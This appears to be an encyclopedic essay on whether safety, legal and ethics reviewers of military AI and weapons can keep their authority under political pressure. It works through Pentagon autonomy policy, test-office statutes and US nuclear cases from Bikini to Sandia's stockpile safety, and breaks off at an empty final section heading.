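# Whether governments can keep safety and ethics review authority over military AI projects against political pressure

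## What review authority consists of and how it can be lost

Review authority is the formal power to judge a project's safety, legality or ethics and have that judgement count. In governments that build or buy weapons, lawyers judge whether a new weapon is lawful, test engineers try it under conditions close to those of war, and senior officials decide whether it may go ahead. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened this work because software can now pick out a target, and in some weapons attack it, without an operator choosing that target. Someone therefore has to judge beforehand whether the software will pick the right targets. Reviewers get their authority from the same governments that want the weapons, and they may not be able to keep it once political leaders press for speed.

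Suppose the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) wants a drone that flies over a battlefield and attacks any tank of a particular model it recognises. Under the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the drone is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Before formal development begins, lawyers must complete a preliminary legal review and the developers must have plans for testing. Three senior officials must then approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior military officer. Engineers then build the drone and test the design. In operational test and evaluation, people other than the developers try it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures.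 Lawyers then complete a final review. Before any unit receives the drone, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that a working group assembled the package of papers, while the senior reviewers were "ultimately making the call". His account predates June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

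### Four strengths of review

Reviewers do not all have the same kind of power. Some only advise, and the decision-maker may ignore their conclusions without any formal step. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, describes its director as the principal adviser to the secretary on such testing. The director also approves the operational test plans of major programmes, which gives him power over how the Pentagon tests a weapon, but he can only advise his superiors when the results are poor.

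Sign-off is an approval that a project must have before it moves to its next stage. It is stronger than advice because the project must wait until the official signs, whereas it can proceed if an adviser does nothing. Much of the pressure on reviewers is meant to change this, so that a project also proceeds when the official does nothing.

A reviewer who can only sign off on a project can do little about a fault discovered between two approvals. The reviewer also needs stop authority, which is the power to halt work already under way without first asking the person in charge of it. Directive 3000.09 requires approval before development and again before fielding. It also requires the armed services to watch for changes that call for more testing, but it doesn't name anyone who may halt a project between the two approvals.

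Review authority also depends on who controls waivers, the formal decisions to excuse a project from a requirement. Whoever grants them decides how binding the sign-off is. For the drone, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the officials responsible for it asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the policy's significant loopholes. A deputy secretary also approved the directive, so the same office issues the rule and grants exemptions from it. The opposite arrangement gives control of waivers to an independent technical authority, an engineering body responsible for the safety standards but not for schedule or budget.

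### What keeps a reviewer independent

A reviewer who fears being fired, has no staff or cannot see the data can do little with formal powers. Reviewers depend most on how they are appointed, their tenure, their budget, their access to information, and their right to report outside the chain of command. The director of operational testing is a convenient example because Congress wrote most of these protections into statute, and officials cannot waive them unless the law allows it.

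The U.S. Code's section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to appoint the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, "without regard to political affiliation" and solely on fitness for the post. It gives the director much less protection from removal. It sets no fixed term, and the president may remove the director without cause. The president must only give both Houses of Congress the reasons, which adds some political embarrassment to a removal but doesn't prevent it.

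The office's budget is better protected. *Title 10, §139*, of the U.S. Code requires the president's budget to show the office's spending in a separate statement, so that a cut is at least visible. It also requires the office to have enough professional staff, though people can dispute what counts as enough. The same section requires the armed services to report their test results, let the director send observers to tests on request, and open their records, data and simulations. The director writes an annual report for defence leaders and Congress, with an unclassified version if the full one is secret, and it should list waivers and deviations from test plans.

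That last duty may matter more than the rest put together, because it takes objections beyond the director's superiors, who already want the weapon, to legislators who may not. But Congress can weaken the protections it has created. In 1993, according to the U.S. Code's editorial notes, it removed a sentence under which the director reported to the secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval", though it kept the annual report to Congress.

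### How pressure removes authority

The plainest way to overcome review authority is an open override, in which a superior reads the reviewer's conclusion and proceeds against it. This leaves a record of who made the decision and when, and the reviewer keeps the same powers for the next case. A waiver is less visible because the project skips the requirement, so there may never be a finding to disagree with. Dismissing the reviewer also affects later cases, because the successor and everyone else in the office know why the post became vacant.

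Other methods leave the reviewer in place but take away the means of reviewing. Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, two legal scholars, call this structural deregulation. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program gives their list of methods: leaving agencies understaffed and without permanent leaders, marginalizing expertise, moving resources elsewhere, filling an agency's time with busywork, and damaging its reputation. Weakening the office that applies a rule is, in their word, "stealthier" than repealing the rule, which is relatively transparent and can be challenged in court. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump’s Campaign of ‘Structural Deregulation’*, applied the idea to the federal government at large in the administration's first weeks. They were not writing about weapons reviewers, but the same mechanism easily applies to them. A test office with full legal powers but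 too few engineers can approve systems it has not examined or become the bottleneck its critics complain of.

*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) argues that presidential power over policymaking requires both control of an agency and experienced people in it. A president who wants an agency to produce something therefore loses by weakening it. A president who only wants a reviewer out of the way loses very little, which makes understaffing attractive (this is an inference from the paper, whose subject is policymaking).

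Reorganisation can change whom the reviewer works for. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put its drone programmes under a single manager. Its memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* lets this manager take "control and directive tasking authority" over staff who work on unmanned systems, in coordination with the heads of their organisations. The memo does not single out reviewers, but a safety engineer who takes daily tasks from the head of the programme under review has lost independence, regardless of formal powers.

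Secrecy can weaken review authority because legislators who do not know that a rule has changed cannot ask what the reviewers thought of it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without public disclosure, and that the new text looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document is unclassified, and the Pentagon had published earlier editions online. Officials told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multiyear process and that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions, which may well be true.

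Redefinition is perhaps the easiest method, since it requires no action against any reviewer. Under the directive, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The operator may select a "specific target group", which under the glossary can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. If the Pentagon rewrote that line, the drone could avoid senior review without any official losing powers. Scope already matters a great deal in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. There is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over completely rewriting them.

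Deadlines reverse the default that gives sign-off its strength, which is that a project waits until the reviewer approves it. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of weapons against hostile drones. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an approving official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The memo also told officials to count delay as a risk in its own right. A corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, tells them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected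 copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction itself changed the route for completed legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel.

Not all of this is an attack on review. Unauthorised drones fly over US bases, and the memo forbids a second safety review of the same system in the same configuration for the same use only when no material change has created a new risk. Repeating the review in those cases seems to have little benefit. In its announcement, printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon also disclaims any breach of law or compromise of safety. But refusal now requires a signed paper, a copy to the task force and an entry in a record of risks, which gives an official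 who has doubts at the end of day ten a personal reason to suppress them.

### When a leader overrides

A little arithmetic helps to show what these methods do. The rule that follows is the author's illustration, with invented numbers, and it assumes a leader who weighs costs and benefits coolly. Such a leader overrides a reviewer when

B > q·p·H + C

Here B is the benefit of speed, p is the leader's estimate of the chance of serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and q is the share of the blame he expects to bear. C is the burden of the override (the argument, the paperwork and the hearing in the legislature). Let B = 10, H = 1000 and q = 0.5.

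| Leader's estimate p | Cost of overriding C | q·p·H + C | Decision, with B = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3 | 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 | overrides |
| 2% (the reviewer's estimate) | 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 | does not override |
| 0.5% | 8 | 2.5 + 8 = 10.5 | does not override |

A leader who thinks the danger is 0.5% goes ahead. The reviewer thinks it is 2%, and the leader would hold back if persuaded of that. In the last row, the leader still believes the danger is 0.5%, but to override the reviewer he must now sign a written waiver and notify the legislature. This raises C from 3 to 8, so the override is no longer worth it to him.

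If the true probability is 0.5%, the expected harm is 0.005 × 1000 = 5, half the benefit, and blocking the project was a mistake. If it is 2%, the expected harm is 20 and the block was right. A high C stops the leader in both cases. Reviewers' estimates may also run high because they share the blame for an accident but get little credit for a weapon that arrives in time.

With these numbers, the project is worth having if the true risk is below B/H, or 1%, but the leader goes ahead if the risk is below (B − C)/(q·H). If C is 3, his cut-off is 1.4%, so he goes ahead with some projects he should leave alone. If C is 8, it is 0.4%, and he drops some that are worth having. C is the right size when the two cut-offs are equal, which happens at C = (1 − q)·B, or 5 here. Nobody can measure these terms for a real weapon, but the formula implies that a leader should lose more by overriding a review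 when he expects to escape more of the blame.

Secrecy lowers q, the share of the blame the leader expects to bear. If that share is only a tenth, the right-hand side is 2 + 3 = 5, and he overrides the review even if he agrees with all of it, including the 2% estimate. Understaffing affects p, because an office without engineers can't give him a well-founded estimate. If a new definition exempts the project from review, C is zero because there is nothing to override.

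### Who should choose the risk

There is a serious case, however, that only the elected leader is entitled to decide whether a weapon goes ahead. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong". *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025) treats this as the principal norm for democracies, while granting that it strains military professionalism. Voters can remove a president but not a general or a test engineer. Reviewers may know how often a drone misidentifies a tank, but that does not make them experts on how much risk a country should accept to avoid losing a war. On this view, a reviewer who blocks a weapon against an elected leader's wishes is making a political decision that belongs to the leader.

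The objection applies to some reviewers more than others. Feaver's norm concerns soldiers and the civilians over them, but two of the three people who must approve the drone are civilian under secretaries who answer to the secretary of defense. The objection is stronger against a reviewer whom no elected leader can overrule or replace. Even then, the leader is often opposed by other elected officials, since Congress wrote the test director's powers into law.

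One reply is that reviewers can inform a decision and make it public without making the decision themselves. Scholars of civil-military relations have had a similar argument about whether officers should resign over orders they think disastrous. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) describes the view of one of them, Golby, that a habit of resigning would destroy the trust on which advice depends, and that the better test is whether officers gave candid expert advice before the decision. Under that test, weapons reviewers would have a demanding advisory role but very little need for a veto. But Feaver's principle that leaders have a right to be wrong surely presupposes that somebody told the leader the risk, and that voters can later find out what he knew. The principle therefore doesn't justify understaffing review, which keeps leaders from learning the risk, or secrecy,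 which keeps voters from learning what the leader knew.

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) gives some reason to think that reviewers who can advise but not veto can hold up against a determined politician. Carpenter finds that the independence of US agencies around 1900 lay "less in fiat than in leverage". Politicians deferred to agencies that had a reputation for doing something nobody else could do and had allies in many different groups. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester, won control of the national forests despite opposition from the Speaker of the House, with support from women's clubs, ranchers, conservationists and the National Board of Trade. The Interior Department had far more formal authority, including over the pensions of Civil War veterans, but remained perhaps the feeblest agency in the government.

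This is encouraging for reviewers only up to a point. Pinchot's bureau could publicise its achievements in millions of circulars, but a weapons lawyer works largely out of sight, on cases that may be classified, and the achievement is usually an accident that did not happen. The democratic objection also still applies in part to leverage. Carpenter defines autonomy as politicians deferring to what officials want even when the politicians would prefer something else, and he himself raises the "specter of unelected officials". Pinchot, for example, used his control of the forests to charge fees that Congress had not envisaged in the law of 1905.

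The authority to stop a project is the hardest review power to defend as only a way of providing information, because a reviewer who halts a project makes a decision, even if it is temporary. Much depends on how the halt ends. If work resumes as soon as an elected leader, or someone answerable to one, signs an order that states the reviewer's objection, the leader loses some days but still decides whether the project continues.

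## Scientific advice in US nuclear programmes, 1945–1990

Almost no reviewers in the early US nuclear programmes had the authority to stop the work. The scientists who judged it could write to an admiral, a commission or a president, but then had to wait for an answer. The government has since declassified many of these letters, so readers can trace what advice achieved when the people in charge wanted to continue.

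The comparison between the wartime bomb programme and a proposed AI "Manhattan Project" has limits. Developers can change AI software after every test, whereas a bomb stays much as its engineers built it. The government also owned nearly all of the early nuclear work, while private companies build most advanced AI.

### Operation Crossroads, 1946

In July 1946, in tests called Operation Crossroads, an Army-Navy task force under Admiral William Blandy exploded two atomic bombs among more than 90 target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Operation Crossroads* (2025), the Navy wanted to answer critics who thought the atomic bomb had made fleets obsolete, and hoped to sail the damaged ships home in triumph. Colonel Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's former medical chief, ran the task force's radiological safety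 section. He could advise Blandy but couldn't order anyone off a ship.

Scientists had warned about the underwater test, called Baker. In the autumn of 1945, weapons experts from the Manhattan Project advised against any underwater test because about half of the radioactive products would stay in the nearby water. In June 1946, the British physicist William Penney told the task force that its planners had overestimated how high the column of water would rise. They expected 12,000 to 20,000 feet, which would spread the radioactivity thinly over a wide area, while Penney expected about 8,000. Warren's section had predicted "extremely serious" conditions if the column stayed below 10,000 feet. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the task force ignored Penney. On 25 July, the column rose about 5,500 feet and collapsed onto the fleet.

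Crews had begun washing the ships in earnest by 1 August. The first hosing removed about half of the radioactivity, and later ones removed very little. The task force limited each person to 0.1 roentgen of gamma radiation a day, but four of the six radiation monitors on the cruiser *Salt Lake City* exceeded this within days. Warren was fairly hopeful at first and wrote to his wife that the work would be over by 14 August, but by 7 August he had changed his mind. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) summarises a memo in which he told Blandy that the crews could not clean the ships quickly "without exposing personnel seriously to radiation" and recommended that they stop on 15 August.

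Blandy accepted only part of this. Colonel Betts, a Manhattan Project observer, reported that the admiral agreed to slow the work but meant to continue "no matter how long it may take". His deputy ordered crews to keep cleaning ten ships that the Navy needed as targets for a third test. Blandy's officers had some reason to resist, because their instruments showed gamma radiation falling day by day and the decks looked spotless. The captain of the battleship *New York* accused the monitors of holding their Geiger counters too close to the deck.

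Warren was most afraid of plutonium. It gives off alpha particles, which do little harm outside the body but a great deal if a person inhales or swallows the source, and the instruments at Bikini could not detect them. On 9 August his staff took samples from the captured German cruiser *Prinz Eugen*, including some from a wardroom where gamma readings were low enough for a man to work eight hours. They concluded that plutonium had spread even there. The next day Warren showed Blandy a film image of a fish from the lagoon, made by the radiation from its own body. Blandy halted the cleaning that day, and Warren credited the image in a letter home.

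Warren had only indirect evidence of plutonium on the ships, according to a later Defense Nuclear Agency history cited by the National Security Archive, though the history called the halt "prudent and conservative". Earlier samples from the *New York* had taken three days to analyse, so a laboratory could hardly have confirmed the *Prinz Eugen* result overnight. Warren's staff probably inferred the plutonium from other kinds of radiation, assuming that the bomb's residues stayed mixed in known proportions. Later studies suggest that he overestimated the danger. Apart from a picture he could now show Blandy, his argument had changed little since 7 August.

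Because the commander backed Warren, his approval was almost a requirement. When officers proposed a few days later to run the engines of the contaminated warships, he wrote a stern memo against any further work without proper safeguards, and the proposal went no further. But the halt came too late for many of the men. Nobody seriously tried to find out who had inhaled or swallowed radioactive material, and few veterans won compensation until Congress relaxed the rules of proof in 1988.

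The cancellation of the third test, Charlie, is less encouraging for safety reviewers. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to cancel it on 7 August, the day Warren wrote his memo. Groves argued that a deep underwater explosion would reveal little of military value and take staff at the Los Alamos laboratory away from building up the stockpile. Blandy disagreed, but the Joint Chiefs sided with Groves, and the president postponed the test indefinitely in early September. Contamination had made it harder to prepare the target ships, which no doubt helped Groves's case, but the Joint Chiefs were persuaded by the argument that Charlie would slow bomb production.

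### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954

The next case went to the president. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Congress had created the committee by statute in 1946 and the president appointed its members, but the commission could ignore its advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired it.

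Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, according to the committee's report (1949). They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommended studies of how to produce more fissile material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a reactor to produce neutrons for several military purposes.

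The committee's technical case against the super was modest. Its members thought that only a test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Even so, they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected mainly to the consequences of success. Once engineers had solved the problem of ignition, they could make the explosion larger simply by adding deuterium, which was cheap. An aircraft could carry a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and a weapon carried by ship would have no technical limit on its power. The committee could see no way to use such a weapon that would spare civilians.

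The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex calling for an unqualified commitment never to build the super, which "might become a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they argued, the existing stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparable reprisal. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" in a minority annex, but wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president invite other countries to pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought it highly probable that existing methods could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

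All eight committee members asked the government to declassify enough about the super for a public statement of policy. For review authority, this was perhaps the report's most important request, because the committee had no allies outside a small circle of people with clearances. A senator let slip the project's existence on television in November, but the public did not see the committee's reasoning before the decision was made.

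The commission then split. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, and two other commissioners, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, opposed an immediate all-out programme, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported development. The Joint Chiefs also favoured development. President Truman turned to a group made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 the three met Truman for about seven minutes. Lilienthal explained his doubts, and Truman, by most accounts, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said they could, he decided to go ahead, and he announced the decision the same day.

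There is a good case that Truman was right to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on designs for one since 1948, so American restraint would not have prevented a Soviet programme from starting. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion fuel in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The majority annex had called it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade, and they needed about six years. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed was also flawed, because by the time a test revealed a violation, the violator would already be years ahead.

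Truman's procedure was also defensible. He was the elected leader and knew that his scientific advisers objected, and most of the committee's argument concerned war, morality and world opinion, on which physicists had no special authority. Feaver has a very similar situation in mind when he says that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong.

The opposing case is that a delay would have done little harm. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test and still caught up quickly. In November 1952 the United States tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than twenty times the yield of the Bikini bombs, which supports the majority's point about reprisals. The committee's technical doubts also held up fairly well. The design it reviewed never worked, and the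 first American hydrogen bomb, tested the same month, used a different idea that Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found in 1951. York's argument seems strong on the military balance but is much weaker on whether Stalin would have agreed to anything, which nobody in the government tried to find out before Truman decided.

Truman overrode the committee openly, and Oppenheimer stayed on it until 1952. His treatment afterwards did more damage to review. Strauss, who had been outvoted on the commission in 1949, became its chairman in 1953, and that December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges were signed by the general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who as a general in 1946 had received Betts's reports from Bikini. Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's Communist associations before and during the war, but they also included opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's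 decision.

In 1954 a hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority based its decision on defects in his character and on his associations, and did not formally punish him for his views on the hydrogen bomb. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

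Oppenheimer had been careless about security and had admitted lying to an investigator during the war, so the charges had some basis. But any scientist who read them could see that they listed his advice alongside his associations. A reviewer of secret weapons cannot get the necessary information without a clearance, so the commission could end Oppenheimer's usefulness as an adviser by withdrawing his clearance, without changing any committee's formal powers.

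### The Fermi 1 reactor, 1955–1969

The Atomic Energy Commission also licensed civilian reactors, which it was trying to promote. In 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build one at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, Fermi 1, was to be a sodium-cooled fast breeder, a type that produces more fissile material than it consumes. Engineers had little experience with fast breeders. A small experimental one in Idaho had partially melted down in November 1955, and engineers did not yet fully understand its behaviour.

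The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the safety of such plants for the commission. At this point it existed only because the commission had chosen to create it. According to its 1962 *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)*, the committee first wrote to the commission's general manager about Fermi 1 in July 1955. It wrote again in June 1956, concluding that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It wanted more experiments before the commission accepted the design.

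Strauss's commission withheld the letter. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, told members of Congress about the committee's doubts that summer, and Senator Clinton Anderson and the governor of Michigan demanded to see the text. The commission would share it only in confidence. In August 1956 it granted the construction permit over Murray's dissent, on condition that the company resolve the open safety questions before operating the plant.

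The two-stage licence limited the risk, because the commission could still refuse an operating permit and research could continue during construction. Labour unions challenged the construction permit in court, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's approach. But a finished plant is much harder to refuse than a proposed one, because the company has already spent its money and a refusal will look like a waste.

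Anderson and his colleagues on the congressional committee for atomic energy responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act is mainly about insurance for nuclear accidents, but it also made the safeguards committee a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor or a large test reactor, and required the commission to publish the committee's reports. In November 1957 the safeguards committee sent Strauss a report on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, and stated that it did so under the amended Atomic Energy Act (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, 1957). A year earlier, the commission could have kept such a report secret.

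The 1957 law still gave the committee no veto. The General Advisory Committee had also been statutory, but that status had helped it little in 1949, so the useful part of the new law was probably the duty to publish the newer committee's advice. If the commission wanted to license a reactor against that advice, it now had to do so publicly, where the reactor's neighbours, their lawyers and Congress could see it. In terms of the earlier illustration, the law raised both C, the burden of an override, and q, the share of the blame the commission could expect to bear.

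The committee used this position to move Fermi 1 forward in steps. In October 1962 it reviewed an application to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its design power. The reactor started the following year, and the commission later allowed higher power.

On 5 October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core of the Enrico Fermi 1 reactor, and some of the fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down, the containment held, and nobody was hurt. In December 1969 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the preparations for a restart in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1*. The plant ran again in 1970, but it never became a commercial success and closed in 1972.

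The 1966 accident is only partial proof that the committee was right in 1956, though critics have often treated it as full proof. The committee had worried that a meltdown might cause an explosion that would break the containment, but the 1966 meltdown caused no explosion. The plate that came loose was a late addition, which the designers had put in as an extra precaution against melted fuel. The accident does show that the commission granted the permit before anyone understood the plant well, but it can't show how near the plant came to a disaster.

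### The safety of old nuclear weapons, 1968–1990

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, found it harder than the reviewers in the previous three cases to identify whom they had to persuade. They studied the chance that a weapon would explode in an accident. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1966 another bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 a third crashed near Thule in Greenland. None of the weapons produced a nuclear explosion, but at Palomares and Thule the weapons' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium.

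On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission numerical standards for new weapons. The standards limited the probability of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and to one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017), a history of Sandia's safety organisation, includes Walske's letter among the events that led the laboratory to set up an independent safety group.

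Sandia's engineers spent the next few years working out how to meet the second figure. A fire can melt solder, turn insulation into a conductor and send current along unintended paths, so the engineers put the parts that detonate the weapon behind a barrier. A switch called a strong link stays open unless it receives a distinctive pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier, a part called a weak link fails at a fairly low temperature, so a fire disables the weapon before the strong link can give way. Engineers also recommended a conventional explosive that is much less likely to go off when something strikes or burns it. The first bombs with the new electrical design entered the stockpile in 1976, according to the timeline in *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, and the first with both improvements followed in 1979.

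The 1968 safety standards applied only to new designs, so thousands of older weapons remained unchanged. In 1973 Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development and reviewed the safety of the stockpile. He concluded that many older bombs did not meet the standards and that some were on aircraft ready to take off. In April 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, briefed Major General Ernest Graves, the Atomic Energy Commission's official for military applications, but Graves took no action.

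Later that year, at some risk to his career, Fowler put the warning in a letter to Graves with the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". He wanted the government to refit or retire the old weapons, and until then to keep them off aircraft except where national security absolutely required it. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, a 1980s modification of an older bomb, includes a copy of the letter among its programme documents. By the time of that report, more than a decade after the letter, many of the unimproved weapons were still in service.

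Sandia's engineers had the best evidence in the government about these weapons, but they had no authority to order repairs. The laboratory advised the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. The Pentagon had custody of the weapons, was ultimately responsible for their safety, and would have to take them out of service for the repairs. Sandia's own management did not want to spend research money on weapons already in the stockpile. No rule required an answer to Peurifoy's warning, so officials could ignore it without overruling him. Sandia lacked the kind of power held by Naval Reactors, the office that controlled the Navy's nuclear propulsion and could refuse to let a reactor run.

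The military had serious arguments against the safety measures. Repairs cost money that the armed services wanted for new weapons, which would eventually replace the old ones anyway. Each added safety switch is another part that may fail in war, and a weapon that doesn't explode when it should is useless as a deterrent. Taking weapons off alert aircraft would have weakened the bomber force while the Soviet arsenal was growing. Above all, no American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

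That last argument is less persuasive than it seems. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. As an illustration, if each accident had the same independent probability p of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would be (1 − p)³².

| Chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident | Chance of no explosion in 32 accidents |
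| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the 1968 standard) | 99.997% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% |

A weapon a thousand times as dangerous as the standard allowed would very probably have had the same clean record, so the record could not settle the dispute. The engineers had to rely on laboratory tests and reasoning about circuits, which generals could easily dismiss as excessive caution.

From 1975, Peurifoy's colleagues gave a talk known as the Burned Board briefing, using a charred circuit board to show the danger that fire could create new electrical paths. According to a tribute to Peurifoy by Nukewatch (2019), more than 5,000 people were briefed, and there were two high-level scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé, before the last weapons he considered unsafe left alert aircraft and the stockpile. Nukewatch says the effort took twelve years, but the time from Fowler's letter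 to the decisions of 1990 was closer to sixteen. In the meantime, in September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons burned for hours on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

Decisions came quickly once concerns about the older weapons became public. The *Washington Post* reported them in May 1990, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one of the worst weapons, a short-range missile, removed from bombers on alert. Meanwhile, the House Armed Services Committee had asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole stockpile. Their December 1990 report largely supported Sandia's engineers. Only about half of the weapons had the improved electrical protection, and the panel urged the government to fit it to the rest or retire them. The panel also questioned newer designs, including a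 submarine warhead that used the more sensitive type of explosive close to the missile's propellant.

Legislators kept asking for more studies. A further one, *Report to Congress*, includes letters from Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Les Aspin in its appendices and grades the safety features of each weapon from A to D. Grades are a crude measure of a complicated device, but they allow a member of Congress without an engineering degree to ask why a weapon on an aircraft has a D.

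Publicity was probably a major reason Cheney grounded the missile in 1990, but not the only one. The Cold War was ending, and he gave up far less by grounding it than his predecessors would have in 1974. The two causes are hard to separate because they arrived within months of each other.

### Why Warren succeeded

Warren had less formal standing than the General Advisory Committee, which was established by statute. He succeeded partly because Blandy could see the danger, whereas the physicists of 1949 were describing a weapon that did not exist and Peurifoy an explosion that had never happened. But the charred circuit board was also visible evidence, and it changed very little for years because most of the thousands of people who saw it lacked the power to withdraw a weapon.

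Blandy had that power, and he was receptive in a limited sense. He resisted for several days, but he listened, partly changed his position and made the final decision himself on the spot. He was also living on the same contaminated lagoon as his men, whereas Graves never had to be on a runway with the bombs described in Fowler's letter.

Blandy accepted Warren's advice to stop when he had little left to gain by refusing it. Most of the ships were surplus or captured vessels, the two explosions had already produced the data that the Joint Chiefs wanted, and the washing was failing anyway. In the terms of the illustration in the previous section, B had almost disappeared. Truman, by contrast, thought that a halt might leave the country behind a hostile power with a decisive weapon, and evidence like the picture of the fish probably would not have changed his mind. Nor was Blandy a model of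 deference to scientists, since he had ignored or overridden earlier warnings when they threatened the Baker test itself.

Publicity mattered where the person in charge was unwilling to listen, as with the law of 1957 and the weapons of 1990. It played no part in the halt at Bikini, which the Navy preferred to keep quiet. But a reviewer who goes public takes a risk. President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957. Under President Nixon, some of its members publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and missile defence, and in 1973 he abolished the committee. He did not need a new law to do so, because the committee existed at the president's discretion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress had written into statute, has outlasted the Atomic Energy Commission and still reviews reactors.

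## Ethics and legal objections inside the US military, 1953–2005

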